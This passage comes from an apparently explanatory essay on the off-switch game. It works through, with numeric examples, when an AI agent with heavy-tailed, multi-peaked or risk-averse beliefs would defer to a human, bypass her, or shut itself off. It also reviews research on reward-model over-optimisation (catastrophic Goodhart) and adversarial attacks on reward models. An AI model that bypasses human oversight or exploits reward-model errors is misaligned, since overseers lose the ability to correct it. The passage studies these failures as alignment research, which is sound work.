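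The human might instead do worse when the stakes are extreme. Suppose an agent has the Student-t belief with a mean of 3, and the human is always right when |U| is below 7 but guesses when it is larger. She is wrong in about 1 decision in 600, less than half the rate the agent would accept if her mistakes were spread evenly. The agent still bypasses her, because her mistakes happen when the most is at stake.

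This pessimistic case seems more natural when heavy tails come from a lack of data. The agent is unsure about extreme outcomes because few have occurred, which also means the human has had little chance to learn to recognise them. Of Rob's two reactions, ignoring the off switch to pursue an unlikely jackpot is more worrying than shutting down for fear of an unlikely catastrophe, which only makes the agent useless.

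### Beliefs with no mean

With fewer observations, the tails are heavier still. After two observations with k = 1, the belief has two degrees of freedom and an infinite variance. Its expected loss is nevertheless finite, at

L = (√(2v + m²) − m)/2

for a positive mean. This is exactly Scarf's upper limit for a belief with a variance of 2v, so an infinite variance does not imply an infinite incentive to ask.

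After a single observation, the belief is a Cauchy distribution, which is a Student-t with one degree of freedom. G and L are both infinite, so the mean, G − L, is undefined, and the agent cannot use expected value to choose between acting and switching itself off. Ignoring values beyond some cutoff gives a finite mean, but that mean depends on the cutoff. For example, if a Cauchy belief with v = 1 is centred on −0.1, cutting it off at −1,000 and 1,000 gives a mean of about −0.1, so the agent would switch itself off. Moving the upper cutoff to 2,000 gives a mean of about 0.12, so it would act.

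Deferring to a rational human is still the best choice, because it is at least as good in every case. But if the human errs at a fixed rate, even the expected difference between asking and acting is undefined (infinity minus infinity), so the agent cannot rank the two. With a logistic human, the expected loss from her mistakes is finite while the expected harm she prevents is infinite, so the agent should ask. The agent could also compare medians or other quantiles, which always exist, but it would then no longer be maximising expected value.

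Weitzman's climate argument similarly leads to an infinite expected value. The forecaster has a Student-t belief about the logarithm of future consumption, after subtracting climate damage. As consumption approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with that fall. The probability of such outcomes falls only as a power of the logarithm's size, which is too slow to offset the exponential rise. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite, however much data the forecaster has.

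Weitzman avoids the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, which depends on how bad a civilisation-ending catastrophe would be. The "dismal theorem" then states that the expected value grows without limit as the assumed badness of that catastrophe increases. Weitzman's point is that setting a minimum makes the expected value finite, but the result depends on a minimum nobody knows how to choose.

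An agent whose action carried this type of risk would have a finite G and an infinite L. It would ask a rational human, but it would switch itself off if she erred at any fixed rate, even one in a billion. If the harm were capped, its choice would depend on the cap, to a degree that varies with the belief. For a Cauchy belief centred on zero, raising the cap from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles L, from about 2.2 to 4.4. If harms grow exponentially, the same change could matter far more.

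Economists disagreed about how widely the theorem applies. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepted that the choice of distribution is important but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude many uncertain situations. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2022) tested it by estimating how heavy the tails are in calculations of the damage from carbon emissions. Two of three widely used climate-economy models did not support the theorem. The third supported it at low discount rates, which give more weight to the distant future, and previously published estimates gave the theorem qualified support.

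Capping how badly off each person can be may not be enough, because Millner shows that some ways of adding up welfare still count a catastrophe as infinitely bad for society. Weitzman (2011), answering critics, was less committed to the particular mathematics than to the simple ideas behind it. A forecaster who has to estimate the spread from limited data should expect more extremes than a Gaussian implies, whether or not any expectation is infinite, and this simpler idea matters more for the off-switch game.

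### Heavy-tailed errors in reward models

So far, the heavy tail has been in an agent's belief about one action. Most of the AI literature on heavy tails is about a different distribution, that of a reward model's errors across many outputs. A reward model's errors could be heavy-tailed overall while an agent had a narrow belief about a particular output, perhaps because the agent had checked that output in another way.

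Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it, links these errors to over-optimisation. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the law depends critically on the tail of the gap between the measure and the true goal. They distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimisation goes from useless to harmful as the gap's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

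In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. Developers first train a reward model on human judgements. They then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model they started with. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the trained model to its probability under the base model, averaged over the trained model's outputs. Developers hope that a model close to the base model will keep producing outputs that the reward model scores reliably.

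Write an output's score as S = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the reward model's error. Theorem 1 states that if a distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, another distribution can have an average as high as you like and a KL divergence from the first as close to zero as you like. The proof moves a small amount of probability to scores above a very high threshold t, enough to give them a total probability of c/t. This raises the average score by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly

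(c/t) × log(c/(t × P(S > t))),

and it shrinks to zero as t increases, because under a heavy tail the logarithm of 1/P(S > t) grows more slowly than t.

For example, suppose the base model's scores follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores above 1,000 have a probability of about 1 in 5 billion. Raising that probability to 1% increases the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.17. Raising the probability of scores above 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 also increases the average by about 15, but with a divergence of 0.0026. With Gaussian scores, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 112.

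Theorem 2 shows that light-tailed distributions don't have this problem, because limiting the KL divergence limits their average. Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models, so if the true values are light-tailed and the errors make the scores heavy-tailed, a model can get an enormous average score while its outputs are no better than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Theorem 4 shows that if errors and true values are light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough can raise the average true value to any desired level.

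Theorems 5 and 6 replace training with a simpler form of optimisation that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold and raises that threshold. If the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the remaining outputs returns to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

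Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues consider a case in which true values are Gaussian with a variance of 1. In this case, scores are exact except for outputs with true values between −1 and 1, whose scores have Gaussian errors with a variance of 4. The errors average zero at every true value, yet nearly all of the highest scores come from these mediocre outputs, because their noisy scores reach extremes more often than true values do.

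### Measurements of the tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the generated texts were roughly Gaussian. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

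Since random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama would almost never have generated it. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama and an average score only about 0.02 higher, so producing this sequence more often would not lead to catastrophic Goodhart.

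Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Earlier research had found that optimising small reward models too hard reduces true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true values are not independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

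Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they raised the scores to a high power, which keeps their order but exaggerates the extremes, and trained a small language model on the transformed scores. Under a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising, but the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in any output's probability more heavily, largely prevented the collapse.

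In another experiment, they trained a model to attack a reward model directly with token sequences that did not have to make sense. Under the KL penalty, the reward model's scores developed a heavier upper tail than a Gaussian. Optimisation can therefore produce extreme scores that never appear with ordinary outputs, so the earlier measurements give only limited reassurance.

"Heavy-tailed" doesn't always mean the same thing in this literature. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses scores with a fixed maximum, where a heavy tail means that many outputs score close to that maximum. The paper's estimates varied widely across 500 prompts, but they measure how heavily scores cluster near the maximum, not the probability of enormous values.

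Bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but the bounded reward may not reflect how much is at stake. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its designers clip the reward, the agent has no reason to take huge gains or losses into account.

### What an extreme score should do to an agent

Kwa and colleagues do not discuss off switches, but we can infer from Theorem 5 how an extreme score should affect deference. Suppose an agent judges a proposed action by a score from a reward model and knows how that model's errors are distributed. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough, an extremely high score provides almost no information about the action, because a huge error explains it better than a huge value. The proof shows that the agent's whole belief, including G and L, returns to what it was before the score. The incentive to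 defer should therefore return to its earlier level too.

Suppose that, before any score, U is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score equals U plus an independent error with standard deviation 1. The table shows the size of the effect by giving Δ for a rational human.

| Score | Δ with Gaussian errors | Δ with Student-t errors (three degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
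| 2 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| 6 | 0.0000017 | 0.15 |
| 20 | practically 0 | 0.31 |

At a score of 2, both agents are about equally confident that the action is good. At 6, the agent with Gaussian errors would bypass a human who made one mistake in a million decisions, while the agent with Student-t errors would still defer to one who erred 14% of the time. If the second agent wrongly assumed that its reward model's errors were Gaussian, it would act without the human when it had the most reason to distrust the score. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of many possible actions will often face such scores.

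The incentive returns only to its starting level, which need not be high. If nearly all actions of that type are safe, the agent has little reason to ask, either before or after it sees the score. If most are harmful, it goes back to preferring shutdown unless the human approves.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out the intermediate cases for true values within a fixed range. As a score becomes extremely high, the estimate of the true value approaches the top of the range if the errors are independent and Gaussian, but returns to the overall average if they are Student-t. Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, lie in between. If U is 1 or −1 with equal chance and the errors have a Laplace distribution with scale 1, no score can raise the probability of the good outcome above 88%, so the agent's Δ is always at least 0.12.

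Even Gaussian errors can mislead if their size depends on the true value. Gui and colleagues prove that an extreme score then points to whichever true value has the most variable errors. If bad actions have the noisiest scores, an extremely high score suggests a bad action. In one of their simulations, picking the top score eventually made results worse even though the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

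*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when this begins to matter for Gaussian scores. Wrong answers catch up with right ones once the number of candidates reaches about

exp(d²/(2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where d is the lead of correct answers in average score, and σ_w and σ_c are the standard deviations of the scores of wrong and correct answers. With a lead of 1 and standard deviations of 1.5 and 1, that is about 7 candidates. Reducing the 1.5 to 1.25 raises it to about 3,000.

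Gui and colleagues also looked for such failures in real data, testing 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers and 32 candidate answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four highest-scoring answers were at least as likely to be correct as an average answer. The six exceptions were all on one set of programming problems. With the reward model InternLM2-7B, choosing the top-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one reduced the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points. An agent that chose a program by such a score would have more reason to ask a human than one that chose at random. The data do not cover more than 32 candidates, and a capable agent may search through far more.

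## Beliefs with several peaks

An agent's doubt about what someone wants often comes down to a few rival explanations. Rob might think that Alice is either treating herself or saving for a house, and that she would value the expensive hotel very differently in the two cases. Rob's overall belief is then a mixture: a weighted average of its beliefs under the rival hypotheses, with the hypotheses' probabilities as the weights. If the hypotheses put U in different places, the mixture has several peaks. (An ensemble of reward models that each give an action their own score is also a mixture.)

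G and L are averages over the belief, so a mixture's G and L are the weighted averages of its components' values. A mixture's Δ can be larger than the weighted average of its components' Δs. Suppose U lies between −40 and 60 if Alice is treating herself, which is Rob's original belief, and between −60 and 40 if she is saving. The first hypothesis has G = 18 and L = 8, and the second has G = 8 and L = 18, so each alone gives Δ = 8. If Rob considers them equally likely, G, L and Δ are all 13.

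The extra 5 is the value of learning which hypothesis is true. Rob would book if it knew that Alice was treating herself, which is worth 10, and would do nothing if it knew that she was saving. On average that is worth 5, whereas booking without knowing is worth 0. If both hypotheses favour the same action, learning which is true adds nothing. An even mixture of Rob's original and confident beliefs, which both favour booking, has Δ = 4.25, the average of their separate values, 8 and 0.5.

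### Two equally likely values

The simplest mixture has two equally likely hypotheses, each giving U a single value. If the standard deviation is 1, these values are one unit above and one unit below the mean.

| Mean | Possible values of U | Expected loss L | L for a Gaussian | Highest error rate at which the agent defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.399 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 or 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.198 | 25% |
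| 1 | 0 or 2 | 0 | 0.083 | none |
| 3 | 2 or 4 | 0 | 0.00038 | none |

At a mean of zero, this belief reaches the upper limit on L, so no other belief with the same variance gives a larger incentive to defer. The uniform, Gaussian and Student-t beliefs gave incentives of 0.433, 0.399 and 0.318.

For a mean m between 0 and 1, L is (1 − m)/2, which falls to zero at m = 1. From there on, the hypotheses differ only in how good the action is, so the human has nothing to veto. The zero at a mean of exactly 1 depends on each hypothesis being a single value. If each is instead a narrow Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the peaks move slightly closer together to keep the overall standard deviation at 1, L rises from 0 to 0.049. At a mean of 3, the same change makes almost no difference to L.

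Unequal probabilities matter more. At higher means, the beliefs that reach the upper limit also have two values, but the harmful one is much less likely than the good one. Two-peaked beliefs can therefore give either the largest or the smallest incentive to defer for a given mean and variance, depending on whether one peak is below zero.

### Replacing the peaks with a bell curve

Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it has understood a request, and that U is 10 if it has and −10 if it has not. The expected loss from misunderstanding is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, so the agent should defer to anyone who errs less than 1% of the time.

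A designer might store only the mean of this belief, 9.8, and its standard deviation, about 1.99, and treat it as a Gaussian. This gives an expected loss of about 0.00000016, which is too small by a factor of more than 600,000. The agent would bypass a human who made one mistake in a million decisions, because the Gaussian puts almost no probability on the misunderstanding, which lies ten standard deviations below the mean. Keeping the hypotheses separate avoids the problem and takes only a little more arithmetic.

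The Gaussian can also overstate the agent's reason to ask, as it does in the table at a mean of 1, but this is usually less harmful than understating it.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure. Developers sometimes combine the scores of several reward models by taking the mean and subtracting a multiple of the variance. In one example, eight of ten models give a response a high score and two flag it as bad. A large enough penalty then pushes the combined score below the lowest of the ten, where no weighted average of the scores could fall. Hahami and colleagues infer from the rule's success in practice that the scores in real ensembles are mostly symmetric with a single peak. That may be true for ordinary responses, but an off switch matters most for the unusual ones that a minority of models flag.

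### What a yes or no cannot reveal

In the original game, the human can only allow the proposed action or switch the agent off. Suppose the agent has two possible actions, worth 10 and 1 under hypothesis A, and 1 and 10 under hypothesis B. If the hypotheses are equally likely, each action has an expected value of 5.5. The human would approve either action under both hypotheses, so L is 0 and the off switch adds no value. If the agent instead asks which action she prefers, it gets 10 for certain, so asking adds 4.5.

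More generally, the question is worth nine times the probability of the less likely hypothesis, so it is worth 0.9 when the agent is 90% sure of A. The question is also worth less when a good compromise exists. If a third action is worth 7 under both hypotheses, the agent can take it without asking, and the question adds only 3.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes a version of the off-switch game in which the human can switch the agent to the better of two actions, one of which may be shutting down. In the paper's example, the difference in value between the two actions is 9 or −9 with equal chance. This is the two-point belief again, with the second action replacing shutdown and Δ = 4.5.

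An agent that can ask about preferences still needs an off switch. The question helps it choose among the goals it has thought of, but an off switch also protects against cases where every action is bad. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of hypothesis C, under which both actions are worth −20, and A and B have 45% each. Acting without asking is now worth 2.95. Adding an off switch raises this by 2, adding the question raises it by 4.05 (if the human picks at random under C), and adding both raises it by 6.05.

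### Choosing questions by their value

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that decides whether to ask in this way. The method, REVOIR, runs on an existing language model and needs no extra training. In their main test, it works as follows:

1. The model lists five guesses about what the user means and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. This is a mixture belief written in ordinary sentences.
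2. The model drafts five possible questions. For each one, it simulates the user's reply under every guess, updates its belief, and drafts and scores the response it would then give.
3. The average score, minus a penalty for long messages, is the value of asking. REVOIR asks its best question if that value is higher than the value of responding immediately.

A common alternative is to ask the question that reduces uncertainty most, but this can waste questions on details that would not change the response. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR scored at best 0.553 out of 1 for correctness, after an average of 5.6 questions. The uncertainty-reducing version scored at best 0.540, and with larger word budgets it asked up to nine questions without improving. Answering immediately scored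 0.495, and a model that had seen the reference answer scored 0.619. A simpler method that drew 20 samples from the model at each step scored 0.564, higher than REVOIR, but used more than three times as many tokens.

The advantage was larger on ADAPT, a set of simulated cooking tasks in which users have unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

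REVOIR also asked fewer questions when the user could reject a response and correct it. At the largest word budget, the average number of questions on CondAmbigQA fell from 5.6 to 2.6, though users also made an average of 1.3 corrections. A veto with an explanation can replace some questions, at least if the first response does no lasting damage.

These results come from users simulated by a language model. In a small check, people agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 judgements about whether an answer was satisfactory. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. With one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering without asking questions beat every method that asked them, provided the model reasoned first. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions, which is a compromise action, and the scoring did not penalise the answer's length.

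REVOIR receives the user's answer but still makes its own decision, so it has the weakness Neth pointed out in agents that only listen. REVOIR shows how a belief with several peaks can make questions worth asking, but it gives the agent no reason to accept being overruled.

The drawback to asking also depends on who else needs the human. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person's attention and can also search for missing information themselves. They prove that no rule that considers each task separately is always optimal, because one agent's question can delay another's. An agent with other work may do best to ask early, since it can do that work while it waits. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced average costs by 18–31% compared with three standard rules.

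### The units of rival hypotheses

Averaging G and L over hypotheses requires a common unit, and a person's choices do not determine one. If a reward function predicts a rational person's choices, the same function multiplied by 100 predicts them equally well. Setting shutdown to zero under every hypothesis fixes the zero point of each scale but not its unit.

Suppose U is 10 under one hypothesis, which has a probability of 90%, and −1 under the other. Then G = 9 and L = 0.1, so the agent leans towards acting and defers only to a human who errs less than 1.1% of the time. If the designer multiplies the second hypothesis's values by 100, L becomes 10. The agent then leans towards switching itself off and defers to a human who errs less than 47% of the time, although the human has not changed. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, make the same point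 about an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right: a theory measured in "micro-utils" would get far more weight than one measured in "utils".

Theorem 1 doesn't depend on the units, because deferring to a rational human is at least as good under every hypothesis. The units affect how much human error or delay the agent will accept.

One solution is to find something that all the hypotheses value equally, such as a minute of Alice's time, and use it as the unit. This can give an unlikely hypothesis enormous influence. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and puts the rest of her belief in a theory that forbids lying unless the lie saves at least 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two theories agree on the value of a life, she should refuse to lie even to save billions of people.

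Normalisation instead sets the unit using the values of a range of options under each hypothesis. Suppose Rob is 60% sure that Alice wants comfort. If she does, the expensive hotel is worth 4, two mid-priced hotels are worth 2 each and no booking is worth 0. If she wants to save money, the expensive hotel is worth −1 and everything else is worth 0. The mid-priced hotels are now full, so Rob can only book the expensive one or do nothing.

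| What the two hypotheses have in common | U if Alice wants comfort | U if she wants to save | Rob's choice without asking | Highest error rate at which Rob defers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (numbers as given) | 4 | −1 | Books | 14% |
| Distance from worst option to best | 1 | −1 | Books | 40% |
| Distance from average option to best | 2 | −4 | Switches itself off | 43% |
| Distance from worst option to average | 2 | −1.33 | Books | 31% |
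| Variance across options | 2.83 | −2.31 | Books | 35% |

*Statistical normalization methods* evaluates such rules by whether equally probable theories get "equal say". Matching the theories' worst and best options fails this test because it ignores everything in between. If an absolutist theory divides almost all options into permissible and forbidden, a single lie would count as much under that theory as the worst catastrophe does under a utilitarian one. Someone with only 1% confidence in the absolutist theory would then have to tell a murderer the truth.

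The rules based on the average option treat mirror-image theories differently. Matching average to best favours theories under which most options are nearly ideal and a few are terrible, which is why the harm in the table grows to 4. The average also depends on which options Rob counts, so adding two more mid-priced hotels to the list would have raised the harm to 6. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* raises a similar problem with the rule, which compares the best policy with a random one even though "random policy" has no clear definition.

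The article argues tentatively for equal variance, though this too depends on the list of options. It also recommends normalising over all the decisions an agent might face instead of one at a time, so that some decisions can matter more than others. This is crucial for an off switch, where the only two options are acting and shutting down. Normalising over those two alone makes U the same size under every hypothesis, so a 1% chance of a fatal fire would count no more than a 1% chance of an uncomfortable bed.

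Even the broader version seems a doubtful way to decide whether an agent should defer. It gives every theory equal influence so that none dominates, but a hypothesis that Alice has a deadly allergy ought to influence dinner more than one about her taste in music. When the hypotheses concern a single person, a common reference point such as her time or money looks more promising, provided the designer checks that no far-fetched hypothesis dominates.

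Ecoffet and Lehman treated the problem as an election. In their Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes to spend over time, and the agent weights the votes by the theories' probabilities. The theories vote strategically, so raising the stakes for one theory may not increase its influence, and a good compromise can lose because it is no theory's first choice. Voting by variance-normalised values reduced these problems but was more sensitive to irrelevant options. *MORAL* (2022) uses a more practical rule, dividing each learned reward by the total that its expert policy earns. That rule would fail if an expert's total were close to zero.

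### One person's wishes or many people's

A collection of human judgements can have several peaks because people want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from a reward model's input, including who made each judgement. In their example, a chatbot that advises students on college admissions could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, but the information is very valuable to the rest.

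To put numbers on this, suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of students and 20 to the other 20%.

| Who decides whether the chatbot gives the information | Average value per student |
|---|---|
| The chatbot, which gives it to everyone | 3.2 |
| Each student, for herself | 4 |
| A majority vote, for everyone | 0 |
| One randomly chosen student, for everyone | 0.64 |

If each student decides for herself, this is an ordinary mixture with G = 4 and L = 0.8, and asking is worth 0.8 more than giving the information to everyone. If a single decision covers all the students and U is their average, the chatbot already knows that U is 3.2. It would learn nothing more about U by asking one student, and her veto would be little better than a random shutdown.

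A standard reward model is closer to the majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks options by Borda count, which is the average proportion of comparisons an option wins. With only these two options, the model would learn that giving the information is worth about −1.4 in its own units, no matter how much data it had. They also prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly someone feels.

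Their alternative predicts a distribution of values for each response. They tested it on a dataset in which people judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and the model was not told which was which. In the version with Gaussian distributions, the text of the responses explained 53% of the variation in value, compared with 89% and 77% for models trained on only one type of judgement. The lower figure indicates that the method had detected the hidden context. But Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that the spread of the predicted values can remain even with infinite data, because it does not represent uncertainty from limited data. An agent could reasonably use this spread as a starting belief about a new user, but it would ask too often if it kept doing so after getting to know her.

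Disagreement in the data may not reflect different wishes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a comparison that splits anonymous answers 50/50. Perhaps everyone answers inconsistently, half the people always prefer one option and half the other, or nobody has a preference but the form requires a choice. The data would look the same in all three cases.

How much an agent gains by asking depends heavily on which case it faces. If people are evenly and permanently divided, the affected person's answer is as valuable as in the two-point belief with a mean of zero. If everyone answers at random, the answer is worthless, and if nobody has a preference, nothing is at stake. Saravanan and colleagues prove that asking the same people twice identifies lasting disagreement, because permanently divided people repeat their answers. A "no preference" option identifies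 the people who don't mind either way.

Judgements pooled from many people may have several peaks, but that would not show that an agent's belief about one person should have several peaks. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, trained a reward model that can represent any number of peaks. Its predictions had more peaks where people disagreed more. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several learning methods on crowd-sourced labels and found that none fitted them well, perhaps because those preferences have several peaks.

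Collecting more varied judgements doesn't settle whose judgements should count. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries that found that preferences about AI behaviour vary with the person and the context. It warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can choose one acceptable answer and discard the others. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may serve a developer, an operator and a user whose interests conflict, and that choosing among them is partly a question of governance.

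This question does not arise in the original game because the person who holds the switch is also the person whose interests define U. When those are different people, a perfectly rational human can be an unreliable overseer. For example, a high-income student who considered only her own interests when deciding for everyone whether the chatbot should mention the Pell Grant would make the wrong decision every time.

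## Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes

An agent that maximises expected value treats a 10% chance of losing 10 and a 10% chance of gaining 10 as cancelling out. Many people would not, and a designer may want a powerful agent to be more careful because some harms are permanent. Up to a point, caution makes an agent more willing to ask a human. But if the human can make mistakes, a very cautious agent prefers to switch itself off rather than ask.

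### Four cautious rules

The simplest cautious rule scores each option by its worst possible outcome. Conditional value at risk, a milder rule, averages only the worst share of an option's outcomes, such as the worst 10%.

Entropic risk uses every outcome but weights harms exponentially. The score of an option with value U is

−β log E[exp(−U/β)],

where β is the agent's tolerance for risk (and has nothing to do with the β of the logistic human). A small β means a cautious agent.

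The philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements one at a time. With three outcomes u₁ < u₂ < u₃, the score is

u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂),

where p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂ and p₃ the probability of getting u₃. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a 90% chance of an improvement counts as only 81%, so the agent is averse to risk.

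If the human never errs, deferring is at least as good as the other options in every case. None of the four rules lowers an option's score when some of its outcomes improve, so deferring never scores below the other options, and at worst it ties with switching off.

Suppose an action is worth 2 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, and the human decides wrongly 1% of the time. Deferring yields 2 with probability 0.891, 0 with probability 0.108, and −10 with probability 0.001. Switching off scores 0 under every rule.

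| How the agent scores its options | Acting | Deferring, no human error | Deferring, 1% error | Choice at 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.77 | Defers |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | −0.28 | 1.62 | 1.57 | Defers |
| Entropic, β = 5 | −1.47 | 1.76 | 1.69 | Defers |
| Entropic, β = 1 | −7.70 | 1.51 | −3.10 | Switches off |
| Worst 20% of outcomes | −4 | 1 | 0.86 | Defers |
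| Worst 10% of outcomes | −10 | 0 | −0.1 | Switches off |
| Worst outcome | −10 | 0 | −10 | Switches off |

Moderate caution makes the agent more deferential. For the expected-value agent, asking scores 0.97 higher than acting. Under the risk-weighted rule and the milder entropic rule, acting scores below zero, so the best alternative to asking is switching off. Asking scores higher than switching off by 1.57 and 1.69, respectively.

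More extreme caution reverses this. The entropic agent stops asking when β falls below about 1.5. The agent that considers only the worst 10% of outcomes will not ask a human who ever makes mistakes, even one in a million decisions. The action is harmful 10% of the time, so the cases where the human stops it, or should have stopped it, fill the worst tenth of outcomes. That tenth includes no gains, so even one mistaken approval brings its average below zero.

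More generally, let α be the share of outcomes, counted from the worst, that the agent considers. If deferring brings no benefit with probability α or more, its score is −εL/α, which is worse than switching off unless ε or L is zero. A slightly larger α makes a big difference. The agent that judges by its worst 20% of outcomes defers to a human who errs up to 7% of the time, while the expected-value agent defers to one who errs up to 36% of the time.

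An agent that switches itself off in this example gives up an average of 1.77 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. People are unlikely to keep using a machine that does this often.

### The entropic score and its Gaussian shortcut

Hahami and colleagues derive the entropic score for reward models by imagining an adversary that replaces the agent's belief p with another distribution Q. The adversary chooses Q to minimize the average reward plus β times the KL divergence of Q from p. It does this by multiplying the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescaling. Substituting this Q back gives the entropic formula. A large β keeps Q close to p, so the score approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary shifts all the weight to the worst outcome.

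For a Gaussian belief with mean m and variance σ², the score simplifies to

m − σ²/(2β).

Developers who subtract a multiple of the variance from an average reward are therefore using the entropic rule as if their belief were Gaussian. For other shapes, the exact score has further terms, starting with the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by 6β². This term raises the score if the long tail is on the good side. The Gaussian form omits it and so penalises potential gains as heavily as potential harms.

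This explains why the earlier agent, which subtracted 0.2 times the variance, switched itself off instead of deferring to a perfect human about an action worth 20 or −20. Its penalty corresponds to β = 2.5. The Gaussian form gives deferring a score of −10, but the exact entropic score is 1.73, so an agent using the exact formula would defer.

The same problem arises in the example of ten reward models in which eight approve of a response and two flag it. Suppose the eight score it 4 and the two score it −4, for a mean of 2.4.

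| β | Exact entropic score | Gaussian form |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 1 | −2.39 | −2.72 |
| 0.5 | −3.20 | −7.84 |

Unlike the Gaussian form, the exact score never falls below −4, the lowest score that any of the models gave.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Gaussian form as the default for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate an estimate of the exact formula. Even the variance is hard to estimate from so few models. With five models, the relative error of the variance estimate is about 71%.

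A heavy lower tail causes a more basic failure. It makes E[exp(−U/β)] infinite for every β, because the exponential grows faster than the probability of extreme harm shrinks. Acting then scores minus infinity, as does deferring to a human with any fixed error rate, so the agent switches itself off however good the action looks on average. With a logistic human, deferring has a finite score only if the human's β is no larger than the agent's. A score calculated from a finite sample would hide the problem, because it would always be finite but would depend mostly on the worst value sampled.

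For heavy tails, Hahami and colleagues suggest using conditional value at risk instead, which is finite whenever the expected loss is finite. This makes the score stable but doesn't guarantee deference. For example, suppose an agent has a Student-t belief with three degrees of freedom, a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and judges each option by the average of its worst 1% of outcomes. Acting scores −1.04, and deferring to a human with a 1% error rate scores −0.01. The agent switches itself off because that scores 0.

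### A penalty is not a question

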